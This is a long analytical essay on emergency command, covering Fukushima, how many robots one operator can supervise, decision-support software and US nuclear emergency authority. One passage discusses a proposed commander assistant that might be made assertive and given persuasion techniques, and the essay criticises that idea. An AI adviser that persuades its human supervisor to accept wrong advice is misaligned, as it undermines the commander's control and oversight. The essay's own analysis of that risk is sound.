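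The site manager, Masao Yoshida, was directing the response for all six reactors from an emergency centre in another building. He and TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo assumed that the condenser was working. At about 5.15 p.m., engineers in the emergency centre used readings from a gauge that had briefly started working again to estimate that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. A working condenser should have prevented the water from falling that fast, but nobody concluded that the condenser was not working. Operators who set out to inspect it turned back at the door of the reactor building because their meter showed unusual radiation.

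At 6.18 some of the panel lights returned and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam outside. When the steam stopped, they feared that the tank had run dry and closed one of the valves again, after only seven minutes. The emergency centre did not learn that they had closed it. None of the operators on duty had ever run the condenser in a real emergency, so they had no experience of how the steam should look or sound. Like the crews at the pumping station fire, they were novices in the situation they faced.

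At about 9.19 p.m. a false gauge reading misled everyone by putting the water 20 centimetres above the fuel. The gauge compared the reactor's water with a reference column, and the heat had probably boiled away part of that column, which made the reading too high. TEPCO later calculated that the fuel had started to emerge from the water at around 6.10 p.m. At about 11.50 p.m. a reading showed very high pressure in the containment vessel, and only then did Yoshida realise that the condenser had failed. He later told investigators that he deeply regretted not having asked repeatedly whether the condenser was working.

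The mistake resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where a panel light also led operators to believe what they expected. It is unclear whether a better judgement would have saved the core, because the fuel began to emerge from the water about two and a half hours after the tsunami. But a better judgement would have given the staff several more hours to prepare for pumping in water and releasing the pressure.

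At 5.12 p.m., Yoshida had the foresight to tell his staff to look into pumping water in with fire engines, which was not in the plant's accident manual. But no team was responsible for this job, and the first water did not go in until about 4 a.m. A commander can think of an option that designers did not foresee, but it achieves little until someone is assigned to carry it out.

### Venting by hand

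Shortly after midnight, Yoshida ordered preparations to vent Unit 1. Venting would release steam and radioactive gas from the containment vessel before the pressure broke it. Because the power was out, workers had to open valves inside the reactor building. The shift supervisor chose three pairs of experienced operators and excluded young staff. The pairs waited until officials reported that nearby residents had left, and the first set out at about 9.04 a.m.

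The first pair opened a valve by hand. The second pair headed for a valve in the basement but turned back when the radiation rose above 1,000 millisieverts an hour, the most their meter could show. At that rate, a person reaches the emergency limit at the time, 100 millisieverts, in six minutes. The third pair did not go. Workers eventually opened the basement valve from outside with air from a portable compressor, and the pressure fell at about 2.30 p.m.

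A robot able to climb stairs and turn a handwheel could have spared the operators their radiation dose that morning, but someone would still have had to decide when to release the gas. Waiting for the evacuation protected the residents from that release but raised the risk that the vessel would fail and expose them to a larger one. Choosing between those risks depends on how much weight to give each group of people and on how well anyone can estimate the pressure.

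### The order to stop the seawater

By the afternoon of 12 March the fresh water for Unit 1 had run out, and Yoshida ordered his staff to use seawater. An explosion at 3.36 p.m. wrecked the hoses they had laid. They laid new ones, and seawater started to flow at 7.04 p.m.

About twenty minutes later, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop, because the government was still discussing the matter. One of its worries was that seawater might restart the chain reaction. Headquarters agreed that he should stop. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore what he was about to say. Then he announced over the video link to Tokyo that the injection would stop, but the pumping continued.

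He had good reasons. The fuel needed water, he had no other supply, and he might not be able to restart the pumps if they stopped. The people in Tokyo were further from the plant and had no better information about it. Many accounts therefore treat the episode as proof that the person on the spot should decide.

The outcome supports that view less than the decision does. Much of the fuel had melted before any seawater arrived, and TEPCO later found that some of the fire engines' water had flowed into other pipes. Yoshida could not have known how much was being lost, so his choice still looks right given what he knew. But he left headquarters and the government believing that no water was going in. If they had relied on that belief for another decision, such as how far to evacuate, his deception could have done harm. It would have been better to give him clear authority over the pumps beforehand,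 so that he had no need to pretend.

People at the scene also made decisions without telling those who needed to know. Early on 13 March, operators at Unit 3 shut down a high-pressure pump they no longer trusted, intending to switch to a low-pressure one. They then could not lower the reactor's pressure enough for the second pump to work. Yoshida did not hear about the shutdown for more than an hour. By then, a day and a half into the accident, he had slept little and was still in charge of every damaged reactor.

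### At the scene or at a screen

Fukushima shows that "at the scene" can mean several things. Yoshida was on the site but could not see the condenser, and the operators, who were much closer, were working in the dark and could not safely reach it. Being near helps only if it gives people information they don't get by radio or cable.

Some information depends on being at the scene. On the roof of the plastics factory that Klein and colleagues describe, firefighters felt the surface give under their boots, a sign that the fire was directly below. No sensor had been installed to detect this. The feeling is hard to report because every roof feels soft to an inexperienced firefighter. The captain on the roof thought the commander was not taking his warning seriously, so he climbed down and repeated it in person. A commander watching a screen in another city would have had only the radio message.

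Knowledge of the site is easier to convey from a distance, provided that someone can reach the person who has it. At the damaged German reactor, a member of the plant's crisis team stayed at a safe distance and identified the right valve from the robot's pictures. The Feyzin employees who had complained about the drain valves could have told a commander about them by telephone. But people rarely write this knowledge down, and a remote commander may not know whom to ask.

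A person can weigh one group's safety against another's from anywhere, although distance may affect the decision. Someone standing beside a crew may find it harder to send them in, or to hold them back when they hear a child. At one house fire that Klein and colleagues describe, the commander was drawn into the rescue. While he helped at a bedroom window, nobody directed the overall response, and the attack on the fire suffered. A commander at a screen cannot be drawn in this way, is out of the heat, and is easier to relieve when tired.

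People far from an emergency can become fixated about as easily as those on site. Headquarters in Tokyo shared Yoshida's belief about the condenser because both relied on the same reports. At the pumping station, the first outside specialists boasted of their courage and climbed the burning tank against the fire chiefs' warnings, but their equipment failed. The next specialists knew what to do because they had fought such fires before. Outsiders are most useful when they have relevant experience or a separate source of information.

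Staff in fire control rooms already make emergency decisions from a distance when they answer calls and send the first engines. NFCC's *Decision-making* notes that they often have to decide quickly and with limited information. Later choices, such as how to relieve tired crews, allow more time for analysis. Software could show a remote commander more of the scene. Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging, in *FAR*, propose an assistant that would combine drone video, sensor data and radio traffic but leave the decisions to the commander. How much the commander sees would still depend on the data link. Martins (2014), in *CHOPIN-CCO*, found data compression critical when developing a command-centre display for human and robot teams, because search and rescue sites usually have little bandwidth. The project also aimed to move some decisions closer to the places they concerned.

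The training experiments give some indirect evidence of how much a commander misses by watching a fire on a screen. Commanders with standard training moved from assessment to action in much the same way in virtual reality, without heat or the smell of smoke, as on the training ground and at the burning house. Their way of deciding therefore does not seem to depend on those sensations. However, the researchers delivered the important facts as scripted events, such as a parent reporting a missing child or a sudden rise in temperature, so the experiments did not test whether a commander would notice something that nobody had thought to report. To test that, researchers could hide a warning in the scene, such as a patch of steel that water no longer wets, and compare commanders who are there with others who watch by video.

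## How many machines one person can supervise, and where supervision fails

A commander who follows a fire by video usually relies on an operator, who may be watching several machines at once. Each machine nominally has a human supervisor, but the operator controls it only if she learns of a problem, understands it and gets a command through before the harm happens.

### Supervisors without control

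Suppose a ground robot sends an alert 20 seconds before it will drive into a gas cloud. Its operator spends ten seconds finishing a task with another robot, eight finding the right picture and working out what is wrong, and two pressing stop. She was on the loop and had a working stop button, but the alert came too late for her to stop the robot before it reached the cloud.

Video takes time to reach the operator, and the operator's command takes time to travel back. If each trip takes half a second and the operator needs a second to react, a robot moving at one metre a second covers two metres between its camera picking up an obstacle and the robot stopping. Operators often cope by moving the machine a little, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving again, which is safe but slow. A frozen picture is more dangerous than a delayed one because nothing in it looks wrong. A running clock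 in the corner of the image is a simple way to reveal the freeze.

A prompt alert and a clear picture of the situation are of little use to a supervisor who has stopped checking. Oxstrand and colleagues note that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its operator is to recognise a failure. Suppose a supervisor approves 20 actions a shift from software that is wrong once in 1,000 actions. She will see an error about once in 50 shifts. Her checking will find nothing in most shifts, so she may start to check less carefully. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and interfere with automation that is working properly, as they did at Three Mile Island.

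### Taking over after a failure

People who watch a machine work tend to understand the situation less well than people who do the work themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people performed a navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness suffered mainly because people were receiving answers instead of working them out.

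Oxstrand and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simplified simulation of an industrial process. More automation improved performance while everything worked, but it worsened situation awareness and performance when something failed. Manual control was steadier when the automation broke down.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the experiments were selected reasonably, but doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex workplaces. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by how much they automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results. A correlation of 1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

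| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The results for situation awareness are the least consistent. Awareness worsened with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

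The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The correlation rose to 0.68 while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 after it broke down. For an emergency, this suggests letting software find the hottest plate on a tank but leaving an operator to choose where to spray, so that she stays ready to take over. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, judging by the table of individual results, so the danger of letting automation choose the action is plausible but not well measured.

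In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations, a task similar to the work of an emergency robot. This experiment showed the greatest improvement in routine performance and the greatest reduction in workload of the 18, but also the greatest loss of situation awareness.

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students, and only three experiments used experts. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies in which drivers of partly automated cars looked away from the road much more often, but it also cites conflicting findings on workload. A designer can reasonably expect some loss of readiness, but cannot use these correlations to calculate how long a particular fire crew would need to take over.

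### Murphy's model and two disasters

Laboratory experiments also leave out the exhaustion and pressure of a disaster. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, reports that human error caused more than half of the failures when responders used robots in disasters, although most deployments succeeded. Her explanation compares the demands on an operator with the attention and mental capacity available. As an inequality, errors become more likely when

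task demands + perceptual demands + teamwork demands > normal capacity − loss from fatigue and stress

Task demands come from the job and the machine, such as flying with an unfamiliar sensor. Perceptual demands come from having to understand a distant place through a camera at ankle height or overhead. Teamwork demands include coordinating with other crews and dealing with officials who watch the operator work. In an emergency, even a routine job can overload an operator, because she may have slept badly and be worried about the consequences. The model's terms have no units, so a commander can use it to look for trouble but not to predict when an operator will fail.

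Murphy illustrates the model with two deployments by the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, which sends robots and their crews to disasters. At the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii in May 2018, five pilots made 44 flights, 16 of them at night. They arrived jet-lagged, often worked in respirators beside deafening explosions, and once worked for more than 24 hours.

On the first night, a pilot who had not flown that model for over a month had to use a new thermal camera near power lines that were hard to see. Electromagnetic interference then made the drone change direction at random, but he completed the mission. Two nights later, when the work had become routine, the crew had to fly a mapping mission three times because the first two flights had not recorded the images correctly. The following day, a drone hovered but did not start its automatic survey. The pilot eventually found that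 he had not reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland.

Murphy attributes the later problems to lack of sleep, since little else had changed. Her explanation is reasonable, but she acknowledges that a software fault could have caused the failed recordings. A rested pilot might also overlook an old altitude limit.

After Hurricane Michael struck Florida in October 2018, the crews had a regular schedule and made 80 flights in four days. Some crews mislabelled data. More seriously, one of two crews working side by side had set its drone to map an area that overlapped the other's. The two drones entered the overlap at the same time and height. The more experienced crew noticed, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. It was unclear whether the other crew had seen the danger.

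Each of those drones had its own crew, so more pilots would not have prevented the conflict. Someone needed to compare the two flight plans before take-off. The same kind of check is needed at a gas site when a water cannon's jet can reach a drone's flight path.

### Two staffing formulas

Murphy and her colleague Jennifer Burke proposed a simple rule for staffing a robot team safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

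A payload is equipment that needs its own operator, such as a camera or a sampling device. A drone with a camera needs three people: one to fly the drone, one to operate the camera and one to watch over safety. Two of the three crews at Kilauea were this size, each with a pilot, an observer and a data manager. A drone and a ground robot with one payload each would need five people, including one for safety.

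The other formula, known as fan-out, estimates how many similar robots one person can manage:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand its situation and give it new instructions. If each robot can work for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore five.

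In a damaged building, the robot may get stuck after 1.5 minutes and need three minutes of careful driving. The formula gives 1.5 robots, so one person can manage only one. Interaction time must also include the time needed to switch between robots. If recalling where each robot is and what it was doing takes an extra 30 seconds, the number one person can manage in the first example falls from five to three.

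Even five robots are too many for one person to supervise if they need help at random moments. The table assumes that each robot works for an average of four minutes and then needs help for an average of one, with both times varying randomly.

| Robots for one operator | Chance that she is busy when a robot needs help | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percent | 0 seconds |
| 2 | 20 percent | 12 seconds |
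| 3 | 38 percent | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 69 percent | 75 seconds |

A 75-second wait is usually harmless for a mapping robot but dangerous for a robot rolling towards a drain full of gas. The real waits could also be longer, because several robots tend to need help at once in an emergency, for example when smoke blocks all their cameras.

Murphy and Burke's rule covers every job that a crew has to do safely, while the fan-out formula covers only how one person divides time between machines. Neither gives a fixed number of robots that one person can supervise, so published limits vary. The limit was three drones in one surveillance simulation and four to eight semi-autonomous robots in a study of operators.

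Planners sometimes assume how many robots one person can supervise without testing it. In *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities*, Khatim and Arief (2026) calculate large savings if one person at an oil site can supervise ten robots instead of three, but they do not test whether anyone could supervise either number. Even if one person could supervise ten patrolling robots, a fire would shorten the neglect time and lengthen the interaction time of every robot near it.

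### One supervisor underground

The best evidence that one person can manage a team of robots comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. The robots searched unfamiliar tunnels for objects such as backpacks, ropes and survivor dummies. Competing teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe how a team led by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, made it manageable for one person to supervise several robots. The robots explored by themselves, shared their maps and bid for tasks, so that the best-placed robot took each one. The operator could mark a region as a priority without planning any robot's route. The software also kept track of objects already detected, which greatly reduced the number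 of reports sent to the operator. The team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-breaker.

*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how another team's robots explored autonomously beyond radio range, then returned to the network to exchange information. The robots had no human on the loop while out of range, because the supervisor could not intervene without a link. This was acceptable because the worst likely outcome was a damaged robot.

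The competition result supports having one person supervise several scouting robots, but not several machines that open valves or spray water on LNG. The objects in the competition did not move, and the teams knew beforehand what kinds to look for. An operator learned immediately whether a report was correct, and a wrong one only used up part of a limited allowance. At a burning gas site, the hazard moves and grows, nobody confirms a judgement in time, and a robot's mistake can injure people.

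Robinson and colleagues then tested how much the supervisor contributed. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours' experience, ran 12 half-hour missions with three or four robots on an outdoor course. They could direct the robots in half the missions but could only check and submit the robots' detections in the rest, so even these "autonomous" missions depended on a person. Safety observers followed the robots in all the missions.

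With an operator directing them, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with a reported 81 without one. The mission-by-mission results for the undirected teams add up to only 79, apparently because two objects were reported after time had run out. Most of the operators' advantage came from getting robots past a narrow gap in one pair of missions. The directed robots found 14 objects there, while the undirected ones could not get through and found seven. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator and 72 without.

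Directing the robots also slowed the operators' response to the robots' detections. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to first look at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they only checked detections. They took a further 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Part of this difference may be due to practice, because each operator ran the directed mission first and then repeated the same course with the same objects.

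In the first directed mission, a robot detected the dummy survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator first looked at the detection after almost 11 minutes and reported it after nearly 14. In the matching undirected mission, a robot took over four minutes to detect the dummy, but the operator was less busy and reported it after less than eight.

The operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per directed mission. If driving were the only work, one person could supervise more than 40 robots according to the fan-out formula. But delays occurred with only three or four, so the formula greatly overestimates the number when interaction time leaves out reading the robots' reports.

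### When to step in

Operators can also do harm by intervening. During an earlier cave run, the CSIRO operators distrusted the robots' autonomy and took over, causing robots to roll over and get damaged. After watching the undirected missions, the operators said they would intervene less. That was sensible on a course the robots could handle, but in a damaged building the same confidence would be overtrust.

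Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how experience affects this judgement. They showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could stop a recording once and give the robot a new destination. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would cover.

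Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or approached an obstacle. With their help, the robot covered no more ground than it did alone, while people with moderate or substantial experience improved its coverage. The experienced group waited longer to give the robot a chance to recover, then pointed it away from the obstacle. In one tunnel, the robot alone outperformed every group. It made no serious mistake there until late in the mission, and only a few people noticed it.

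Operators' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2. A commander should therefore not choose an operator based on how confident they feel.

The study included only five experienced people, and eight of the 27 participants did not complete the confidence ratings. Its statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as coming from different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The advice to wait needs particular care near a fire, because steel goes uncooled while a water cannon is off target, whereas a robot stuck in a tunnel loses only time while it tries to free itself.

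In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) simulated teams of four to ten robots at a nuclear site and concluded that human collaboration shortened jobs while intervention lengthened them. These results follow largely from how the simulation defined the two terms. "Collaboration" meant that an operator helped a robot with its task, which cut the task's difficulty to a third, and "intervention" meant that an operator took a robot away for another purpose, which automatically made its task fail.

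The chance of failure in the simulation was

(radiation dose + task difficulty) / 200

For a robot with a dose score of 40 and a task difficulty of 60, the calculated chance of failure is 50 percent. An operator's help reduces the difficulty to 20 and the chance of failure to 30 percent. Because this benefit is assumed, it is not evidence that remote control makes nuclear work easier.

When a central planner assigned tasks to four robots, taking one away reduced the average number of completed jobs from 5.85 to 3.85 out of a possible seven. With ten robots, the average fell only from 6.45 to 6.20. A commander who wants to be able to divert a robot needs a spare, especially in a small team.

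### Keeping the supervisor in control

Variable autonomy is meant to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem by letting an operator take back parts of a job. Oxstrand and colleagues tested this in two experiments, comparing a system that let people delegate any of four tasks with a fixed arrangement in which the automation proposed actions and the person chose. In the first experiment, the two systems performed similarly. In the second, delegation worked better in normal conditions but did not improve situation awareness or the response to faults. The process was simple, and the first experiment used students with little training, so professional crews might do better. Still, a team should not assume that an operator is ready to take over just because the system allows it.

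The handover from software to operator went better in DLR's valve experiment, described earlier. Participants had kept moving the arm themselves, so they did not have to rebuild their understanding from nothing. Keeping operators physically involved may help more than giving them a switch between modes, although nobody has compared the two in a fire.

Another remedy is to view the robot from a second camera, such as the one on the robot that followed the main robot in the German nuclear exercise. This can show that the robot is about to tip or that its arm has missed a handle, which the robot's own camera may not show. The second camera should have a separate radio link if possible, so that one fault does not cut off both pictures. A second person helps to interpret the pictures. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than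 one responder alone, though the effect might be smaller for tasks other than search.

The incident commander should not also operate a robot. CSIRO's operators took longer to examine detections when they were also directing robots, and a commander has many more demands on her attention. She can tell the operator what she needs to know, such as whether water is reaching the top of a sphere, and leave the operator to decide how to find out. One person should pass all requests to the operator, so that the operator does not have to deal with several officials asking for different pictures.

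Crews should rehearse handovers, including ones caused by a failure. Before taking control, the new operator needs to know where the machine is, what it is doing, what has stopped working and how soon something could go wrong. She should then say that she has control, and the previous operator should confirm it. Without that exchange, both operators might try to steer the machine, or neither might. If a rehearsed takeover takes 40 seconds, an alert 20 seconds before harm comes too late, so the machine must either alert the operator earlier or respond automatically.

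Training should include automation that gives wrong answers. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The experience reduced overtrust but did not eliminate it. Murphy also recommends giving crews a warm-up area to refresh their skills before a mission, and avoiding new equipment or software updates during an emergency. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone manufacturer's compulsory update introduced a dangerous bug. Rest periods are another precaution, but Murphy accepts that crews sometimes have to work day and night.

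Robots can also alert their operator when they need help. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially the novices, preferred this to deciding for themselves when to intervene. But as with DLR's valve software, this works only if the robot detects its own mistake.

If no supervisor responds, the machine needs a safe default that suits the hazard as well as the machine.

| Machine and situation | Risky default | Safer default |
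|---|---|---|
| Drone beside a gas cloud | Fly straight back | Leave by a planned upwind route and land |
| Scouting robot in an empty building | Stop in a doorway | Retrace its path to the last point with a signal |
| Water cannon cooling a sphere | Stop spraying | Hold position and keep spraying |
| Arm touching a shock-sensitive vessel | Let go and withdraw | Hold still and keep its grip |

These defaults can become unsafe as the emergency changes. The wind may turn and carry gas across the drone's escape route, or firefighters may enter the area the cannon is spraying. Updating the defaults takes attention that neither staffing formula counts separately.

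The machine also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer:

longest wait = time to harm − time the default needs − safety margin

Suppose a cannon's jet slips off a heated sphere and engineers estimate that the steel can stay dry for three minutes. Re-aiming takes 30 seconds and the team wants a one-minute margin, so the operator has 90 seconds to respond before the cannon re-aims by itself. With the random calls for help described earlier, an operator with five robots would take longer than that to respond to about a third of calls. With three robots, she would be too late for about one in nine. If the cannon cannot re-aim reliably by itself, it should have its own operator, while robots that can safely stop and wait share another.

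## What software may advise and what the rules leave to people

A supervisor with too many machines to watch could use more software to sort the data they send back. Software aids for commanders and control-room staff combine readings, forecast where a fire or plume will go, find procedures and propose actions. A person still makes the decision, at least formally, but their control over it depends on being able to tell when the software is wrong.

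### How the aids work

Suppose a thermal camera puts a steel plate at 120 °C while a sensor fixed to the plate reads 420 °C, each with a typical error of 30 degrees. A standard way to merge readings gives more weight to the more precise one:

T = (T₁/σ₁² + T₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

T₁ and T₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Combining the readings gives 270 °C, with an apparent error of only 21 degrees, but the true temperature is probably not near 270 °C, whichever instrument is at fault. The readings differ by 300 degrees, about seven times what ordinary errors would produce, so the software should show both and warn the operator. Steam in front of the camera could cause such a gap.

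A simple plume forecast for a steady release at ground level uses

C = Q / (π · u · σy · σz)

C is the concentration on the ground directly downwind, Q is the amount released each second and u is the wind speed. The terms σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. If Q is wrong by a factor of ten, so is C. An error in wind direction can be worse, because the warning then goes to the wrong people. Five kilometres downwind on an overcast day, about 95 percent of the plume lies within 650 metres of its centreline. A 20-degree error moves the centreline by 1.8 kilometres, so the forecast misses the plume.

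In March 2011, the Fukushima plant could not supply the release rate for Japan's forecasting system, SPEEDI. Analysts ran the system with an assumed rate, and officials did not use the results to plan the evacuation. Some residents went north-west, into an area that the plume later crossed. The government's investigation committee thought the forecasts could still have helped people choose when and in which direction to leave. The formula supports this, since the release rate, Q, changes the concentration but not the direction. Japan's parliamentary investigation was more sceptical that such forecasts could have guided the first evacuations.

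Software that retrieves procedures usually turns each passage of a manual into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and does the same with the operator's question. It fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question, and a large language model (LLM), which generates text from patterns in its training data, uses them to write an answer. Procedures for two reactors at one site may differ by a single valve number, and that difference can easily be lost. If the software fetches the right passage 98 percent of the time and summarises it correctly 98 percent of the time, about 4 percent of its answers are wrong. Displaying the original page and its revision date gives the operator a chance to notice errors.

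The assistant that Schrön and colleagues propose for fire commanders would also suggest tactics. Their example is a road accident involving a lorry carrying hazardous cargo. A screen lists the problems in order of priority, and the commander accepts or rejects each one with buttons large enough for gloved hands. A second list ranks the dangers and gives reasons, such as video of a suspected leak. If the commander plans to catch the leaking liquid in a basin, the assistant might suggest plugging the hole instead and tell her which fire engine carries a wedge of the right size.

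Knowing what every vehicle carries would be useful, since a busy commander could easily forget the wedge. But each stage depends on the one before. If the software has a 90 percent chance of getting each stage right as it identifies the problem, ranks the dangers and chooses a tactic, it has only a 73 percent chance of getting all three right. The assistant is meant only to advise, but Schrön and colleagues raise the possibility of making it assertive and giving it persuasion techniques. A persuasive assistant would weaken the commander's control most when its advice was wrong.

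### Whether advice improves decisions

Schrön and colleagues had not built a prototype when they published the concept in 2025, so it has no error rate to compare with a commander's. Research on other tasks gives some reason for caution. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. The experiments ranged from spotting fake reviews to medical diagnosis, so they can only suggest what would happen at a burning plant.

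Time probably matters as well. The table uses Swain and Guttmann's 1983 estimates, described earlier, of how often a control-room crew fails to diagnose a fault. The adviser's 5 percent error rate, the crew's acceptance of all correct advice, and the share of wrong advice the crew catches are assumptions.

| Time available | Crew alone fails | Wrong advice the crew catches | Crew with adviser fails |
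|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 percent | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 20 minutes | 1 percent | 80 percent | 1 percent |
| 30 minutes | 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 0.25 percent |

According to these figures, the adviser helps a hurried crew but harms one with half an hour to think. The crew with more time trusts the adviser too much and accepts some wrong answers that it would not have reached alone.

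A crew can reduce this by recording its own diagnosis before it sees the software's. If the crew had ten minutes and the errors were independent, crew and software would both be wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Exactly one of them would be wrong in 14 percent of cases, and the crew would need time to settle the disagreement. The errors would not be independent if both relied on the same false gauge, as everyone did at Fukushima.

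### The December 2025 warning

In December 2025 the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it, as did the FBI and a centre of the US National Security Agency. Under "Reliability" in a table of risks, the agencies warn that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". By safety they mean physical safety, not cyber security.

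The guidance is voluntary, and the warning is about making decisions. Elsewhere the agencies accept models that recommend actions to operators, and their list of established and potential uses includes small predictive models in local controllers that help maintain a known safe state. They also count some safety instrumented systems as AI, although these run on fixed logic, so the warning's phrase "AI such as LLMs" can't sensibly mean all AI. The agencies don't specify which models between an LLM and a small model with a few inputs the warning covers, so a plant's engineers have to decide.

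Their main reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can invent plausible but false information. LLM developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A model may become less accurate when the plant changes its process, and engineers may not be able to tell why it chose an action. Attackers can manipulate its data or instructions. Operators who rely on it may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

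CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's ability to control equipment without a human in the loop, and to keep the option of returning to conventional automation or manual operation. They suggest training staff to check the software's output against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses. They also prefer designs that send plant data out to the AI without giving it a permanent route into the control network.

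The best argument against the warning is that people do not meet the standard either. A crew with ten minutes to diagnose a fault may fail one time in ten. Crews' performance also varies from day to day, and experts cannot always explain their decisions, like the fire chief who judged hot tanks by touch. If an LLM failed only one time in twenty, keeping it out of the decision would make the plant less safe.

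This is a good argument about diagnosis under time pressure if someone has measured the one-in-twenty figure on accidents like the one in progress. Such accidents are rare, and a simulator reproduces only what its designers thought of. Average error rates also don't show that fifty plants using the same model could all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas fifty crews would probably make different ones. The argument fails for emergency shutdown, because fixed logic already does better than a crew or an LLM. The warning is therefore well founded for shutdown, but for diagnosis it rests more on missing evidence that good tests could supply.

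### Named people at US nuclear plants

US nuclear emergency plans separated advice from decisions long before LLMs existed. In 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency released a public draft of their guidance, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*. It calls for an emergency coordinator on shift at all times who can start any emergency action immediately, without anyone else's agreement. The plan must specify which duties the coordinator may not delegate, such as deciding to notify the authorities outside the plant and deciding to recommend protective actions like evacuation to them.

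The 1980 edition of the guidance reserved both decisions for the coordinator. According to NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), the agencies issued the final version of the new edition in December 2019, and the NRC accepts its criteria as a way to comply with the regulations. Plants may propose alternatives. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Proposed Guidance in NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Section II.B* explains that putting one person in overall command helps a plant set priorities and keep the response unified.

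The draft's staffing table, in NRC and FEMA's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, shows who advises that person. One staff member evaluates the plant's condition and recommends how to classify the emergency. Others calculate likely radiation doses. Until someone else takes over the role, the shift manager approves the classification and authorises workers to exceed their normal dose limits. The draft doesn't include authorising doses in its examples of duties to keep, but the table still assigns it to a particular person. Software could do much of the advisers' work without changing who decides.

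Responsibility can shift quickly, however. Within an hour of an alert, the second-lowest of four emergency classes, another coordinator should take over the emergency response from the shift manager so that she can concentrate on the reactor. In a more serious emergency, a director at a separate facility typically takes over making recommendations to the public authorities. Each newcomer has to understand the accident before making the decisions reserved for that role.

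Classification suits software best because the plant defines thresholds for each class in advance, and staff can observe when they are crossed. NRC rules allow a plant 15 minutes to declare an emergency after its instruments show that it has crossed a threshold, then another 15 to notify state and local governments. Under the planning guidance's assumptions, a major release could begin between half an hour and several hours after the accident starts, so in the fastest case officials might hear of the emergency just as the release began. Software that recognised the threshold at once could save most of the first 15 minutes, though a person would still have to question implausible gauge readings.

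Recommending evacuation involves more than checking a threshold, because moving hospital patients can kill them and the wind forecast may be wrong. The plant makes the recommendation, but state or local officials decide, and they may know that a bridge is closed or a school is full.

Dose decisions also require both calculation and judgement. US guidance for emergency workers sets a general limit of 50 millisieverts, 100 to protect valuable property when a lower dose isn't practicable, and 250 to save lives or protect large populations. Volunteers who understand the risks may exceed 250. If a valve takes 20 minutes to reach and open in a field of 600 millisieverts an hour, the worker receives 200. Software can calculate that dose and suggest a shorter route. The shift manager must decide whether opening the valve would protect enough people to justify using the 250-millisievert limit, and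 the worker can question that decision before going in.

An emergency may also call for an action that the plant's licence forbids. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure, as NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains.

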